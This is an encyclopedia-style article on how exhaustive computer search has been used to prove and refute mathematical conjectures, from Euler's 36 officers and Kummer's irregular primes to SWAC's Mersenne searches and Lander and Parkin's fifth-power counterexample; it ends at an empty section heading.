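# Brute-force computer search in mathematics and its effect on what counts as a proof

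## What a search can prove and what it cannot

Brute-force search, or exhaustive search, means answering a mathematical question by checking every case in a finite set. Mathematicians did this by hand long before they had machines, and called it proof by exhaustion. Since the late 1940s they have used computers, which can check billions of cases, and some of the resulting proofs are so long that no person will ever read them. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued for about fifty years over whether these are proofs in the ordinary sense.

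A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but nobody has proved or refuted. A proof is a chain of reasoning from accepted starting points that leaves no case in which the statement could fail. A counterexample is a case in which a general claim fails, and a single one refutes the claim. The search space is the set of all cases a search has to account for, such as every way of filling a grid or colouring a set of numbers. A search can account for a case without examining it individually. *The Science of Brute Force* (Heule and Kullmann, 2017) defines brute force as exploring all possibilities "at least implicitly", so a program that rules out a million cases for one shared reason has dealt with all of them.

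### Claims about infinitely many numbers

Many well-known conjectures are about infinitely many numbers, so a computer cannot prove them by checking every case. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes (numbers such as 7 or 13, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves). For example, 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5. A computer can check even numbers for years, but whenever it stops, infinitely many remain. The search will eventually find an exception if the conjecture is false and will run forever if it is true, but until it finds one, nobody watching can tell which is the case. The conjecture is still open, according to a November 2026 update from the science blog Explaining Science (2019).

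Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, attribute the limits of brute-force search to the logical form of the statement being tested. They describe brute force as "generate-and-test", which means listing candidates and checking each one mechanically. This procedure can prove that something exists by finding it, but it can prove that nothing exists only if a further argument limits the search to finitely many candidates. So a search could refute Goldbach's conjecture but could not prove it by itself.

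A computer search might be unable to refute the Collatz conjecture even if it is false. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 5, for example, the sequence is 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. A counterexample could enter a loop that misses 1, which a computer would detect. But it could also grow forever, and no finite run can establish that a sequence will never come back down.

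### Four outcomes

Nearly everything that mathematicians have got out of such searches falls under four outcomes, here with an example of each.

- The search turns up a counterexample. Pierre de Fermat guessed that 2ᵏ + 1 is prime whenever k is a power of two, but 274,177 divides 2⁶⁴ + 1.
- The search empties a finite space. Nobody can colour the numbers 1 to 5 in two colours without putting some sum a + b = c entirely in one colour, because all 32 colourings fail.
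- The search verifies a claim to a bound. The Collatz rule brings every number up to 2⁷¹ down to 1.
- A reduction theorem turns an infinite claim into a finite check. Four colours are enough for every possible map, because mathematicians proved that a finite list of checks would settle the matter, and a computer did the checks.

A counterexample completely disproves a conjecture, however it was found, and is usually easy to confirm. The astronomer Thomas Clausen found the factor 274,177 of 2^64 + 1 in the nineteenth century, and one long division shows that he was right, although how he found it without a machine is still a mystery, according to Klyve and Stemkoski (2006) in *Graeco-Latin Squares and a Mistaken Conjecture of Euler*. Some counterexamples cannot be confirmed so easily. The Williamson conjecture was that matrices of a certain kind exist in every size, so a counterexample is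 a size at which none exist. Dragomir Đoković found one in 1993, at size 35, and had to search the whole space for that size, according to Bright, Kotsireas and Ganesh (2019) in *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems*.

Checking every case in a finite space and finding no example also proves that none exists, provided the search missed nothing. A search that doesn't cover every case can provide only evidence, however long it runs. In 2010 the Polymath project, an online collaboration of mathematicians, looked for long sequences of +1s and −1s that stay balanced in a particular sense. They found many of length 1,124 and, after a great deal of computing, none longer. Timothy Gowers, one of the mathematicians involved, later said this had convinced him that 1,124 was the limit. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa found a sequence of length 1,160, and their program also eliminated every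 possibility at 1,161, which proved that 1,160 is the limit.

Checking every case up to a bound proves a conjecture only for those cases. Elsenhans (2025), in *Collatz Conjecture*, states as a theorem that the conjecture holds for all n up to 2⁷¹, and the proof is the computation reported by Barina (2025) in *Improved verification limit for the convergence of the Collatz conjecture*. By November 2026, Barina's project page, *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem*, gave the limit as 2,075 × 2⁶⁰, or about 2.4 × 10²¹. With the algorithm in Angeltveit (2026), *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz Conjecture for all n<2^N*, doubling the range takes less than twice as long. But infinitely many integers remain above any limit, so raising it cannot alone prove the full conjecture.

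It is harder to say how much a large bound should raise anyone's confidence, and the Mertens conjecture is the standard warning. Give each whole number a score: +1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if the number of primes is odd, and 0 if some prime occurs more than once. The conjecture was that for every x above 1, the scores up to x add up to less than √x, ignoring the sign. By the 1970s computers had confirmed this up to 7.8 billion. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved the conjecture false without finding a specific x at which it fails, and the smallest such x is still unknown. Bright and colleagues place it above 10¹⁴, far beyond the range checked in the 1970s, and below e raised to the power 1.59 × 10⁴⁰.

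Reducing an infinite claim to finitely many cases and checking them all proves the whole claim, provided both the reduction and the checks are correct. The proof of the reduction may be long and hard, as it was for map coloring, or it may take one sentence. It is short for a question posed by the mathematician Ronald Graham, who asked whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two parts so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that this is already impossible for the numbers 1 to 7,825. Any split of all the positive whole numbers also splits those, so the answer to Graham's question is no.

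Nobody had a guarantee beforehand that a number like 7,825 existed. Dean and Naibo point out that if a good split of all the numbers had been possible, the same procedure would have gone on to larger and larger cases without ever showing that it was. The same may be true for three parts instead of two. Heule and Kullmann report a good three-way split of the numbers up to ten million, and they think it conceivable that the truth about three parts will never be known.

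### Five numbers in two colours

The colouring problem from the list above is small enough to do in full. The question is whether each of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 can be coloured red or blue so that no sum a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour. Here a and b may be equal, so 1 + 1 = 2 counts. Each number has two possible colours, so there are 2⁵ = 32 colourings.

Half of the 32 colourings are redundant, because swapping red and blue everywhere does not change whether a colouring is good. It is therefore enough to check the 16 in which 1 is red. Searching only one of the cases that are the same up to relabelling is called symmetry breaking, or isomorph rejection.

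The search then colours the remaining numbers in order, trying red first. As soon as a sum breaks the rule, it undoes the last choice and tries the other colour. If both colours have failed, it goes back to the previous number. This method, called backtracking, runs into six dead ends here.

| Colours so far | Sum that breaks the rule | Full colourings ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 2 red | 1 + 1 = 2 | 8 |
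| 1 red, 2 blue, 3 red, 4 red | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 |
| 1 red, 2 blue, 3 red, 4 blue | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 |
| 1 red, 2 blue, 3 blue, 4 red, 5 red | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 |
| 1 red, 2 blue, 3 blue, 4 red, 5 blue | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 |
| 1 red, 2 blue, 3 blue, 4 blue | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 |

The last column adds up to 16, so every case is covered and no good colouring exists. The first row rules out the most colourings. If 1 and 2 are both red, the rule is already broken, so all eight ways of colouring 3, 4 and 5 can be discarded at once. Discarding a partial object along with everything that could be built from it is called pruning, and it is why searches through astronomically large spaces can finish.

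Colouring the numbers in a better order makes most of the table unnecessary. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 5 must be blue, because 1 + 4 = 5. Now 3 cannot be red, because 1 + 3 = 4 would be all red, and it cannot be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5 would be all blue. This argument requires no guessing after the first step. The saving grows with the size of the problem. Heule and Kullmann treat a variant with nine numbers, in which a and b must differ, and reduce 512 colourings to six cases by choosing carefully which number to colour next.

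The puzzle has a solution for the numbers 1 to 4, with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue. To prove that four is the largest size that works for two colours, it is enough to check this colouring, which anyone can do at a glance, and rule out every colouring of 1 to 5. Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, starts from this puzzle and goes on to the version with five colours, where the largest size is 160. The exact answer for six colours is unknown, but *A new lower bound for the sixth Schur number* (2026) gives a lower bound of 537. The two-colour result also extends to the infinite case, by the same one-sentence reduction as in Graham's problem. Any red and blue colouring of all the positive whole numbers includes a colouring of 1 to 5, so it must contain a sum in one colour.

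### Euler's 36 officers

A brute-force search can be done without a computer. In a 1782 paper, Leonhard Euler asked whether 36 officers, one of each of six ranks from each of six regiments, could stand in a 6 × 6 square so that every row and every column contains each rank once and each regiment once. The ranks alone would form a Latin square, a grid in which every symbol occurs exactly once in each row and column, and so would the regiments. The two squares would also have to be orthogonal, which means that laying one over the other produces every pair of rank and regiment exactly once.

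Euler was sure that the answer was no. He proved it for the regular patterns he could describe, which left the irregular ones. Here he found transformations that do not affect whether a square has an orthogonal partner, so that one square could stand for as many as 720. That is symmetry breaking, some two centuries before computer scientists needed it. But then he stopped. By his own account, which Klyve and Stemkoski quote, he had examined 50 or 60 squares and thought it very likely that no solution existed, and he added that a full enumeration would deserve the attention of mathematicians. (He also conjectured that squares of side 10, 14, 18 and so on have no solution either, and there he was wrong.)

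Thomas Clausen seems to have been the first to prove that no two 6×6 Latin squares are orthogonal. In 1842 the astronomer Heinrich Schumacher wrote to Carl Friedrich Gauss that Clausen had done so by dividing the squares into 17 families. Clausen's written proof does not survive. The oldest surviving proof, which Gaston Tarry published in 1900, also uses 17 families.

There are 812,851,200 Latin squares of side six. Reordering the rows or columns of a square does not affect whether it has an orthogonal partner, so one may assume that the first row and first column both read 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Each of these "reduced" squares represents 6! × 5! = 86,400 squares (Andersen 2007, *The history of latin squares*). That leaves 9,408 cases, few enough for Tarry to account for them all by hand.

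Mathematicians found this proof by exhaustion laborious and looked for a neater one. Julius Petersen published a geometrical argument in 1902, but Paul Wernicke showed in 1910 that it was incomplete. The exhaustive proof had no such gap, so exhaustion is not always the less trustworthy method. Stinson eventually published a four-page proof in *A Short Proof of the Nonexistence of a Pair of Orthogonal Latin Squares…* (1984).

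Clausen had also considered squares of side ten, and Schumacher reported his opinion that the same method might be beyond human powers there. Mathematicians now rely on SAT solvers, certificates and proof assistants for searches of that size. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a formula built from true-or-false variables can be made true. The five-number puzzle would have one variable per number, true for red and false for blue. The sum 1 + 4 = 5 would become two conditions, that at least one of 1, 4 and 5 is red and that at least one is blue. A certificate is a record of a search that a separate, simpler program can check. The table of six dead ends is a small certificate, since a reader can confirm each sum and see that the rows cover all 16 colourings without trusting whoever made the table. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), is a program that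 checks every logical step of a proof written in its own language.

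## Checking conjectures case by case on the first computers

The US Army paid for ENIAC, the first electronic general-purpose computer, mainly to calculate firing tables for artillery. On the Friday of the Fourth of July weekend in 1946, the number theorist Derrick H. Lehmer arrived at the University of Pennsylvania to use it for something else. He brought his wife Emma, also a number theorist, and their two teenage children. Lehmer sat on the committee preparing to put the machine to use, and ENIAC's co-inventor John Mauchly stayed through the weekend as operator, according to De Mol (2009), *Doing Mathematics on the ENIAC. Von Neumann's and Lehmer's different visions*.

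Lehmer wanted a quick way to recognise primes. If p is an odd prime, then 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by p. A few composite numbers, such as 341 = 11 × 31, pass the same test, so anyone relying on it needs a list of the exceptions. To compile one, Lehmer needed to know, for primes p up to 4.5 million, which power of 2 first leaves remainder 1 on division by p. A person would try only the divisors of p − 1 as exponents, but ENIAC tried every exponent in turn. Lehmer reckoned that this took less than 2.4 seconds at worst, while trying only the divisors would have meant preparing stacks of punched cards by hand.

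Other pure mathematicians got machine time in much the same way. At Manchester, Max Newman had a Royal Society grant to build a computer and wanted it to serve pure mathematics. According to Booker's *Turing and the Primes*, he proposed searching for large primes, partly to test the Manchester Mark 1 and partly for publicity. Alan Turing, the machine's main user, also used it in June 1950 to test the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that certain points connected with the distribution of primes (the zeros of the zeta function) all lie on one line.

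Lehmer temporarily lost his post at Berkeley for refusing to take a loyalty oath, and so became director of the Los Angeles institute that ran SWAC, the fastest computer in the world in 1950. Emma Lehmer did much of the coding, though she was not on the payroll. After a budget cut in 1953, the institute could offer number theorists only spare hours on the machine, and sometimes not even those.

### Fermat's last theorem, one exponent at a time

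Fermat's last theorem is the statement that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had already proved it for n = 4. A solution for n = 15 would also give one for n = 3, because x¹⁵ = (x⁵)³, and the same reasoning leaves only the odd prime exponents to prove. Each exponent still allows infinitely many choices of x, y and z, so people, and later computers, checked the conditions of theorems that prove the statement for a whole exponent at once.

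In 1847, the German mathematician Ernst Kummer proved the first theorem of this kind that covered many exponents. A natural approach is to use complex numbers to split xᵖ + yᵖ into p factors, then reason about those factors as if they were ordinary whole numbers. Gabriel Lamé presented such a proof to the Paris Academy that year (Corry, 2008, *Number crunching vs. number theory*). The proof fails because in some number systems a number can split into primes in more than one way. Among the numbers a + b√−5, for instance, 21 is both 3 × 7 and (4 + √−5)(4 − √−5), and none of these factors splits further.

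Kummer assigned each prime p a whole number, the class number, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails for the exponent p. Mathematicians now call p regular if it does not divide its class number. Kummer proved Fermat's last theorem for every regular prime.

He also found a way to recognise regular primes without computing class numbers, which grow very fast. It uses the Bernoulli numbers, fractions that appear in formulas for sums of powers. Leaving out the zeros, they are B₂ = 1/6, B₄ = −1/30, B₆ = 1/42, B₈ = −1/30, B₁₀ = 5/66, B₁₂ = −691/2730 and so on. A prime p is regular exactly when it divides none of the numerators from B₂ to Bₚ₋₃. For 13 the list stops at B₁₀, and 13 divides neither 1 nor 5, so it is regular. For 37 the list continues to B₃₄, and 37 is irregular because the numerator of B₃₂ is 7,709,321,041,217, which is 37 × 208,360,028,141.

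The only other irregular primes below 100 are 59 and 67. In 1857 Kummer published three conditions that together prove the theorem for an irregular prime:

- p divides the first of two factors into which Kummer had split the class number, but p² does not.
- A certain unit (a number whose reciprocal also belongs to the number system) does not behave like a pth power when one works with remainders.
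- p³ does not divide a certain Bernoulli number.

Kummer verified all three conditions for 37, 59 and 67, which gave him Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent below 100. The first condition already fails for 157, because 157² divides the class number.

Going further took mostly arithmetic, but hardly anyone did it for some seventy years. The main exception was Harry Vandiver, a high-school dropout who taught at the University of Texas and spent most of his career on the problem. In 1920 he found gaps in Kummer's argument for the irregular primes. Dmitry Mirimanoff had since proved the case of 37 separately, but 59 and 67 were open again, more than sixty years after Kummer had apparently settled them.

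Vandiver worked out corrected criteria and divided the arithmetic among graduate students, some of whom had electric desk calculators. By 1930 they had covered every exponent below 307. He then enlisted the Lehmers, who devised faster formulas for the Bernoulli numbers. According to Corry's *Hunting Prime Numbers*, Derrick Lehmer estimated about 20 hours for each new number, a third of that for typing the result, and the 105th took 70 hours. By 1939 they had reached exponent 619, and going further with desk calculators was impractical.

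The Lehmers programmed SWAC for the problem in June 1953. The program had to determine only whether p divides the numerator of a Bernoulli number, and Vandiver had formulas that answer this using small numbers. It therefore never computed the Bernoulli numbers themselves, which can run to thousands of digits for primes near 2,000. One tests p against B₂ₐ by raising every whole number between p/6 and p/4 to the power 2a − 1, adding the results and taking the remainder on division by p. For p = 37 the whole numbers are 7, 8 and 9. Testing B₃₂ means raising them to the 31st power, which leaves remainders of 33, 29 and 12. These add up to 74, which is twice 37, so the final remainder is zero.

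If the remainder is not zero, p does not divide that Bernoulli number. A remainder of zero is inconclusive, because the formula multiplies the Bernoulli number by another factor, and p might divide that factor instead. So the program computed the factor next. For 37 and B₃₂, the factor leaves remainder 35, so 37 must divide B₃₂ and is therefore irregular. If p did divide the factor, the program tried a second formula and, if necessary, a third, much longer one. It also added up the sums for all the values of a. The total must be a multiple of p, and the program would have halted if it was not, but this never happened.

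Each irregular prime p then needed its own proof. Vandiver rewrote one of his criteria so that a machine could apply it. The program used the smallest prime of the form kp + 1 (for p = 37, this is 149, with k = 4). For each Bernoulli number whose numerator was divisible by p, it computed a certain product modulo this new prime and raised it to the kth power. If the result was never 1, Fermat's last theorem held for exponent p. A result of 1 would have been inconclusive, and the program would have had to try a larger prime, but the smallest one always worked.

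In 1954, the Lehmers and Vandiver published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for all exponents below 2,000. Checking the largest prime exponent took about three minutes. By 1955, Vandiver, John Selfridge and Charles Nicol had extended the proof to 4,002. The last stretch, from 2,520, took about a hundred hours of machine time.

The SWAC run also exposed mistakes in the earlier work. The people calculating by hand had wrongly classed 389 and 613 as regular, and had missed one of the Bernoulli numbers divisible by 491. The argument published in 1937 therefore did not cover those three exponents, and nobody noticed for sixteen years.

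None of this brought a general proof closer. In 1976 Samuel Wagstaff extended the check to prime exponents up to 100,000, but Harold Edwards pointed out soon afterwards that the theorem might still be "false for all primes beyond some large bound". No condition known to guarantee the theorem for a prime exponent had been proved to hold for infinitely many of them. Andrew Wiles proved the whole theorem in 1994 by an entirely different method.

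The computations did change minds about how common regular primes are. Vandiver had expected them to become rarer and perhaps run out, but only 118 of the 302 odd primes below 2,000 (39%) were irregular, with no sign of a trend. That agrees well with a later heuristic estimate that about 61% of all primes are regular, though as of 2008 Corry knew of no proof that there are infinitely many regular primes.

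Vandiver also cared about whether a prime p ever divides the second factor of its class number. In 1953 he told the Lehmers that a proof of Fermat's last theorem would be no reason to stop computing unless it also settled that question. Others continued the computations after Wiles proved the theorem. Joe Buhler and colleagues published results for primes up to 12 million in 2001, and William Hart, David Harvey and Wilson Ong passed two billion in 2016. They found no prime that divides its second factor, so the conjecture that none exists is verified to that bound.

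### Robinson's Mersenne primes

A Mersenne number has the form 2ⁿ − 1, and it can be prime only if n is prime. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed the exponents up to 257 that he believed give primes. He wrongly included 67 and 257 and left out 61, 89 and 107. By 1947 people had tested every exponent in his range by hand.

Turing, Newman and the engineers Tom Kilburn and Geoff Tootill ran the first electronic search for Mersenne primes, which have the form 2^n − 1, on the Manchester Mark 1. Booker dates it to the summer of 1949, though other accounts give 1951. They confirmed the known primes and continued up to n = 433, in what Turing described as an unsystematic way, but found no new ones because the next is at n = 521. They did not save the remainders, so nobody could later compare their results with another run.

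The remainders come from the Lucas–Lehmer test, which Édouard Lucas described in 1876 and Derrick Lehmer later refined. The test starts with 4. Each step squares the current number, subtracts 2, and keeps the remainder on division by 2ⁿ − 1. For any odd prime n, 2ⁿ − 1 is prime if the remainder after n − 2 steps is 0, and composite otherwise. For n = 5, the divisor is 31 and the sequence is 4, 14, 8, 0, so 31 is prime. When the number is composite, the last remainder usually looks like a random string of digits, but every correct run produces the same string, so matching remainders from two runs are good evidence that neither went wrong.

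Raphael Robinson wrote a program for this test without ever having seen a computer and posted the punched cards to the Lehmers. It ran on SWAC on 30 January 1952, without a bug, and found that 521 and 607 both give primes. The exponent 1,279 followed in June, and 2,203 and 2,281 in October. (A computer had set the record for the largest known prime only the year before, when Jeff Miller and David Wheeler found one of 79 digits on EDSAC at Cambridge, according to PrimePages' *The Largest Known prime by Year*.)

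SWAC's memory limited the search to exponents below 2,304. The test took about a minute for 521 and an hour for 2,281, and Robinson estimated that a minute of machine time replaced more than a year of work at a desk calculator. He ran every exponent without a known factor at least twice and accepted a remainder only after getting it on two different days.

These precautions proved useful when Emma Lehmer compared the results with the older hand calculations. Four remainders by the French calculator E. Fauquembergue and one by C. B. Barker were wrong. The numbers were still composite, but the hand calculations had not shown it. *Mersenne Numbers* (1987) therefore lists Robinson's run, rather than the last of the hand tests, as the first set of correct computations sufficient to check Mersenne's list.

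Robinson's search settled which exponents below 2,304 give primes, but not whether there are infinitely many Mersenne primes. It also left untested the conjecture that using a Mersenne prime as the exponent always gives another prime. This holds for 3, 7, 31 and 127, but the next Mersenne prime is 8,191, an exponent far beyond what SWAC could handle. In 1953 Wheeler spent a hundred hours testing 2⁸¹⁹¹ − 1 on the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois. The remainder was not zero, so the conjecture is false.

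### When a bound completes a proof

Checking every case up to a bound can supply half of a proof if a theorem covers everything above the bound. One example is the weak Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that this is true of all sufficiently large odd numbers, but for a long time the threshold was far too high for anyone to check the cases below it. Even in 2002, the best threshold, found by Ming-Chit Liu and Tianze Wang, had more than 1,300 digits. In 2013 Harald Helfgott lowered it to 10²⁷.

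There are far too many odd numbers below Helfgott's threshold of 10²⁷ to check one at a time, so Helfgott and David Platt relied on an earlier result. Tomás Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had already verified the Goldbach conjecture for even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Helfgott and Platt computed a rising sequence of primes, each less than 4 × 10¹⁸ above the one before, and continued it to 8.875 × 10³⁰, well past the threshold. Subtracting a suitable prime in the sequence from any odd number below that limit leaves an even number of at most 4 × 10¹⁸. That even number is the sum of two primes, so the original number is the sum of three. Computing a few trillion primes therefore replaced more than 10³⁰ separate checks.

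Helfgott's analytic argument also relied on a computation. It required a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, to hold only within a finite range, which Platt had checked by computer.

Computers have checked the ordinary Goldbach conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved it for all even numbers beyond some threshold, however large. Nobody has proved the Collatz conjecture for all numbers above Barina's limit either. Extending either bound is useful mainly to someone who has, or hopes to have, a theorem covering all larger numbers.

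### Proof "purely by ideas"

Number theorists had their own reasons for ignoring computers. In his 1897 report on algebraic number theory, which shaped the field for decades, David Hilbert wrote that he had tried to avoid Kummer's elaborate computations so that proofs could proceed "purely by ideas". His friend Hermann Minkowski wanted as little blind calculation and as much forethought as possible. Corry argues that this outlook, as much as the labour involved, explains why so few people extended Kummer's results. It also affected what journals would print. When Derrick Lehmer offered his Bernoulli numbers to the *Annals of Mathematics* in the 1930s, its editor Solomon Lefschetz rejected them at once and suggested depositing them in a library or sending them to "some obscure journal".

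Machine time was also expensive, and administrators saw little reason to spend it on problems without applications. Even mathematicians who were offered time did not always see a use for it. In March 1952 Emma Lehmer invited Vandiver to name a "pet problem" for SWAC. He replied that none occurred to him, although he had been doing calculations on Fermat's Last Theorem by hand for decades. More than a year later, the Lehmers suggested using the machine for that problem.

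The early enthusiasts disagreed about what the machines were for. De Mol contrasts Lehmer with John von Neumann, who came to computing from fluid dynamics and weapons work. Von Neumann saw no point in printing huge tables, because nobody could absorb them. He wanted a few numbers, or a yes or no, that would build intuition where theory was stuck. Lehmer considered number theory an experimental science and tables its observations, and he wanted the computer to inspect any table too long for a person. Both valued computation largely as a guide to what might be true. On that view, a verified bound is worth having even though it proves nothing about the remaining cases and hardly counts as progress on Hilbert's view.

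Lehmer also wanted theorems, by which he meant statements about infinitely many things. In 1962 he, Emma Lehmer, William Mills and Selfridge published one that a computer had largely worked out. A cubic residue of a prime p is the remainder when some cube is divided by p. The cubic residues of 13, for example, are 1, 5, 8 and 12. Alfred Brauer had proved in 1928 that every sufficiently large prime has three consecutive cubic residues. The new theorem is that every prime has such a triplet, with thirteen exceptions, the largest being 283, and that the first triplet never lies beyond 23,532, 23,533 and 23,534.

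The proof covers infinitely many primes with a finite tree of cases. The number 1 is always a cubic residue. If 2 and 3 are as well, then 1, 2, 3 is a triplet, which settles every such prime, however large. Otherwise the program worked through the consequences of the other possibilities for 2 and 3, then for 5, 7 and so on, and closed a branch as soon as a triplet had to appear. Nobody knew beforehand whether all the branches would close, but they did, and the search produced the number 23,532.

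### What computers settled between 1946 and 1970

The table lists some of the better-known results of the period, including two searches in number theory that refuted conjectures of George Pólya and Leonhard Euler, and one search in finite geometry.

| Year | Question | Machine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Which composite numbers pass Fermat's test for primes? | ENIAC | None of the four: a table of data |
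| 1949 | Are there new Mersenne primes up to exponent 433? | Manchester Mark 1 | None of the four: an unsystematic search |
| 1950 | Riemann hypothesis, first 1,104 zeros | Manchester Mark 1 | Verified to a bound |
| 1952 | Which exponents below 2,304 give Mersenne primes? | SWAC | Finite set searched in full |
| 1953 | Does every Mersenne prime, used as an exponent, give another? | ILLIAC | Counterexample |
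| 1953–55 | Fermat's last theorem, exponents below 4,002 | SWAC | Verified to a bound |
| 1956 | Riemann hypothesis, first 25,000 zeros | SWAC | Verified to a bound |
| 1956 | Is there only one projective plane of order 8? | SWAC | Finite set searched in full |
| 1958 | Pólya's conjecture on numbers of prime factors | EDSAC | Counterexample |
| 1962 | Which primes have three consecutive cubic residues? | IBM 7090 and earlier IBM machines | Reduction to finitely many cases |
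| 1965 | Goldbach's conjecture up to 100 million | A Los Alamos computer | Verified to a bound |
| 1966 | Euler's conjecture on sums of like powers | CDC 6600 | Counterexample |

Few of these computations settled a conjecture. Three of the twelve lines in the table record refutations of general conjectures, and a list of well-known results probably overstates their share, since a refutation is more memorable than another routine extension of a bound. The most famous problems in the table, those of Fermat, Riemann and Goldbach, were all still open in 1970. Only the work on cubic residues proved a general statement about infinitely many numbers, and it did not confirm an existing conjecture, because nobody knew what the theorem would be until the search finished.

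## Disproving conjectures in number theory by computer

A computer can help refute a conjecture by finding a counterexample, which other people can then check, or by supplying the numerical results for a proof that one exists. Mathematicians proved in 1958 that a conjecture by George Pólya about prime factors had a counterexample, and they found one two years later. They have also proved that the Mertens conjecture has a counterexample, but they have not yet found one.

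### Four fifth powers

Two squares can add up to a square (3² + 4² = 5²) and three cubes can add up to a cube (3³ + 4³ + 5³ = 6³), but two cubes cannot add up to a cube. In 1769 Euler conjectured that it always takes at least n nth powers to make another nth power. He was right for cubes, since that case is Fermat's last theorem for exponent 3.

Lander and Parkin (1966) refuted the general claim in a two-sentence paper, *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on sums of like powers*. They worked at the computing centre of the Aerospace Corporation, a contractor to the US Air Force. Their direct search on a CDC 6600, the most powerful computer of its time, found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which a reader can check by hand.

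| Number | Fifth power |
|---|---|
| 27 | 14,348,907 |
| 84 | 4,182,119,424 |
| 110 | 16,105,100,000 |
| 133 | 41,615,795,893 |
| Sum of the four | 61,917,364,224 |
| 144 | 61,917,364,224 |

A reader can check Lander and Parkin's counterexample to Euler's sum of powers conjecture, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, by hand, without trusting the CDC 6600 that found it. Lander and Parkin also wrote that 144⁵ is the smallest fifth power that is a sum of four positive fifth powers. Accepting that claim requires trusting the search, because the equation gives no information about smaller cases.

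Even a misprint does little harm to such a counterexample. The science writer Brian Hayes came across the equation in a 1970 paper that had 85 in place of 84. As Hayes (2014), in *Four Fifths = A Fifth*, points out, that version cannot be right, because 27, 85 and 133 are all odd, which makes the left side odd, while 144⁵ is even. He recovered the correct number by trial and error, and then again with a short program that repeated the search on a laptop in about 30 seconds. (The program stops at the first solution it meets, so it confirms the equation but not that it is the smallest.)

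The check is also the same no matter who or what found the numbers. This is also true of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a statement about polynomials, that an AI system found in 2026. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* is about that counterexample.

Lander and Parkin's equation refutes Euler's general claim but settles the question only for exponent 5. The question is still open for every higher exponent, according to *Euler's Sum of Powers Conjecture*, a page in Epoch AI's list of unsolved problems. Even for fifth powers, solutions are very rare. Mathematicians count only primitive solutions, in which the five numbers have no common factor, because multiplying all five by 2 or 3 gives another solution. *The fourth known primitive solution to a^5+b^5+c^5+d^5=e^5* (2026) presents only the fourth found in sixty years, and nobody knows whether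 there are infinitely many.

### Ruling out cases by their remainders

Hayes caught the misprint by looking only at remainders on division by 2. Tests of this kind, called congruences, can remove most cases from a search before the computer does any heavy arithmetic. They worked especially well for the exponent 4, where a counterexample to Euler's conjecture would be a solution of A⁴ + B⁴ + C⁴ = D⁴.

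The fourth power of an odd number leaves remainder 1 on division by 16, and the fourth power of an even number leaves 0. If D is even, the remainders of A⁴, B⁴ and C⁴ must add up to a multiple of 16. Each remainder is 0 or 1, so all three must be 0. All four numbers are therefore even, and the solution is not primitive. So in a primitive solution, D is odd and exactly one of A, B and C is odd.

Division by 5 gives a similar rule. The fourth power of any number that is not a multiple of 5 leaves remainder 1, so in a primitive solution D is not a multiple of 5 and exactly two of A, B and C are. Together the two rules exclude more than 98% of all ways of choosing the four numbers.

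The second rule also limits the possible values of C, the number that is not a multiple of 5. Since A⁴ and B⁴ are both multiples of 5⁴ = 625, D⁴ − C⁴ must be one too. For any given D, only 4 of every 625 values of C pass this test, and the program can discard the rest without looking for A and B.

A filter like this is a form of pruning. It removes only cases that cannot be solutions, so the search is still exhaustive as long as the reasoning about remainders is correct.

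According to the online encyclopedia MathWorld, Morgan Ward showed in 1948 that there is no solution with D up to 10,000, and Lander, Parkin and Selfridge (1967), in *A survey of equal sums of like powers*, raised that limit to 220,000. Twenty years later Noam Elkies found that

2,682,440⁴ + 15,365,639⁴ + 18,796,760⁴ = 20,615,673⁴.

Elkies found his solution without checking every case. Dividing the equation by D⁴ turns it into a question about fractions, and *Elliptic curves and integral solutions to A^4+B^4+C^4=D^4* recounts how he reduced that question to finding points with rational coordinates on elliptic curves. Known rational points on these curves can be combined to give new ones, so the method also proved that there are infinitely many solutions, which no search could have done.

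It did not reveal the smallest one. Roger Frye programmed a search that Elkies had outlined, based on the same condition that D⁴ − C⁴ is a multiple of 625, and ran it for about 100 hours on Connection Machines, early massively parallel computers. He found

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴,

and, according to MathWorld, proved that no smaller solution exists. The filter is easy to see at work here. The number that is not a multiple of 5 is 217,519, and 422,481 + 217,519 = 640,000, which is 625 × 1,024. Since D + C always divides D⁴ − C⁴, the condition holds.

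The 1967 search stopped just over halfway to the smallest solution. Its result was correct but gave little reason to believe that no solutions exist. By a rough count, the number of sums A⁴ + B⁴ + C⁴ below N⁴ grows in proportion to N³, while about one in every N³ of the whole numbers up to N⁴ is a fourth power. If the sums fell at random, each tenfold increase in N would add roughly the same number of solutions on average, and that number might well be less than one. Going from 10,000 to 220,000 is not much more than one such increase. A later search by the mathematician D. J. Bernstein covered every D below 21 million and found only seven primitive solutions.

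### Pólya's conjecture and Haselgrove's disproof

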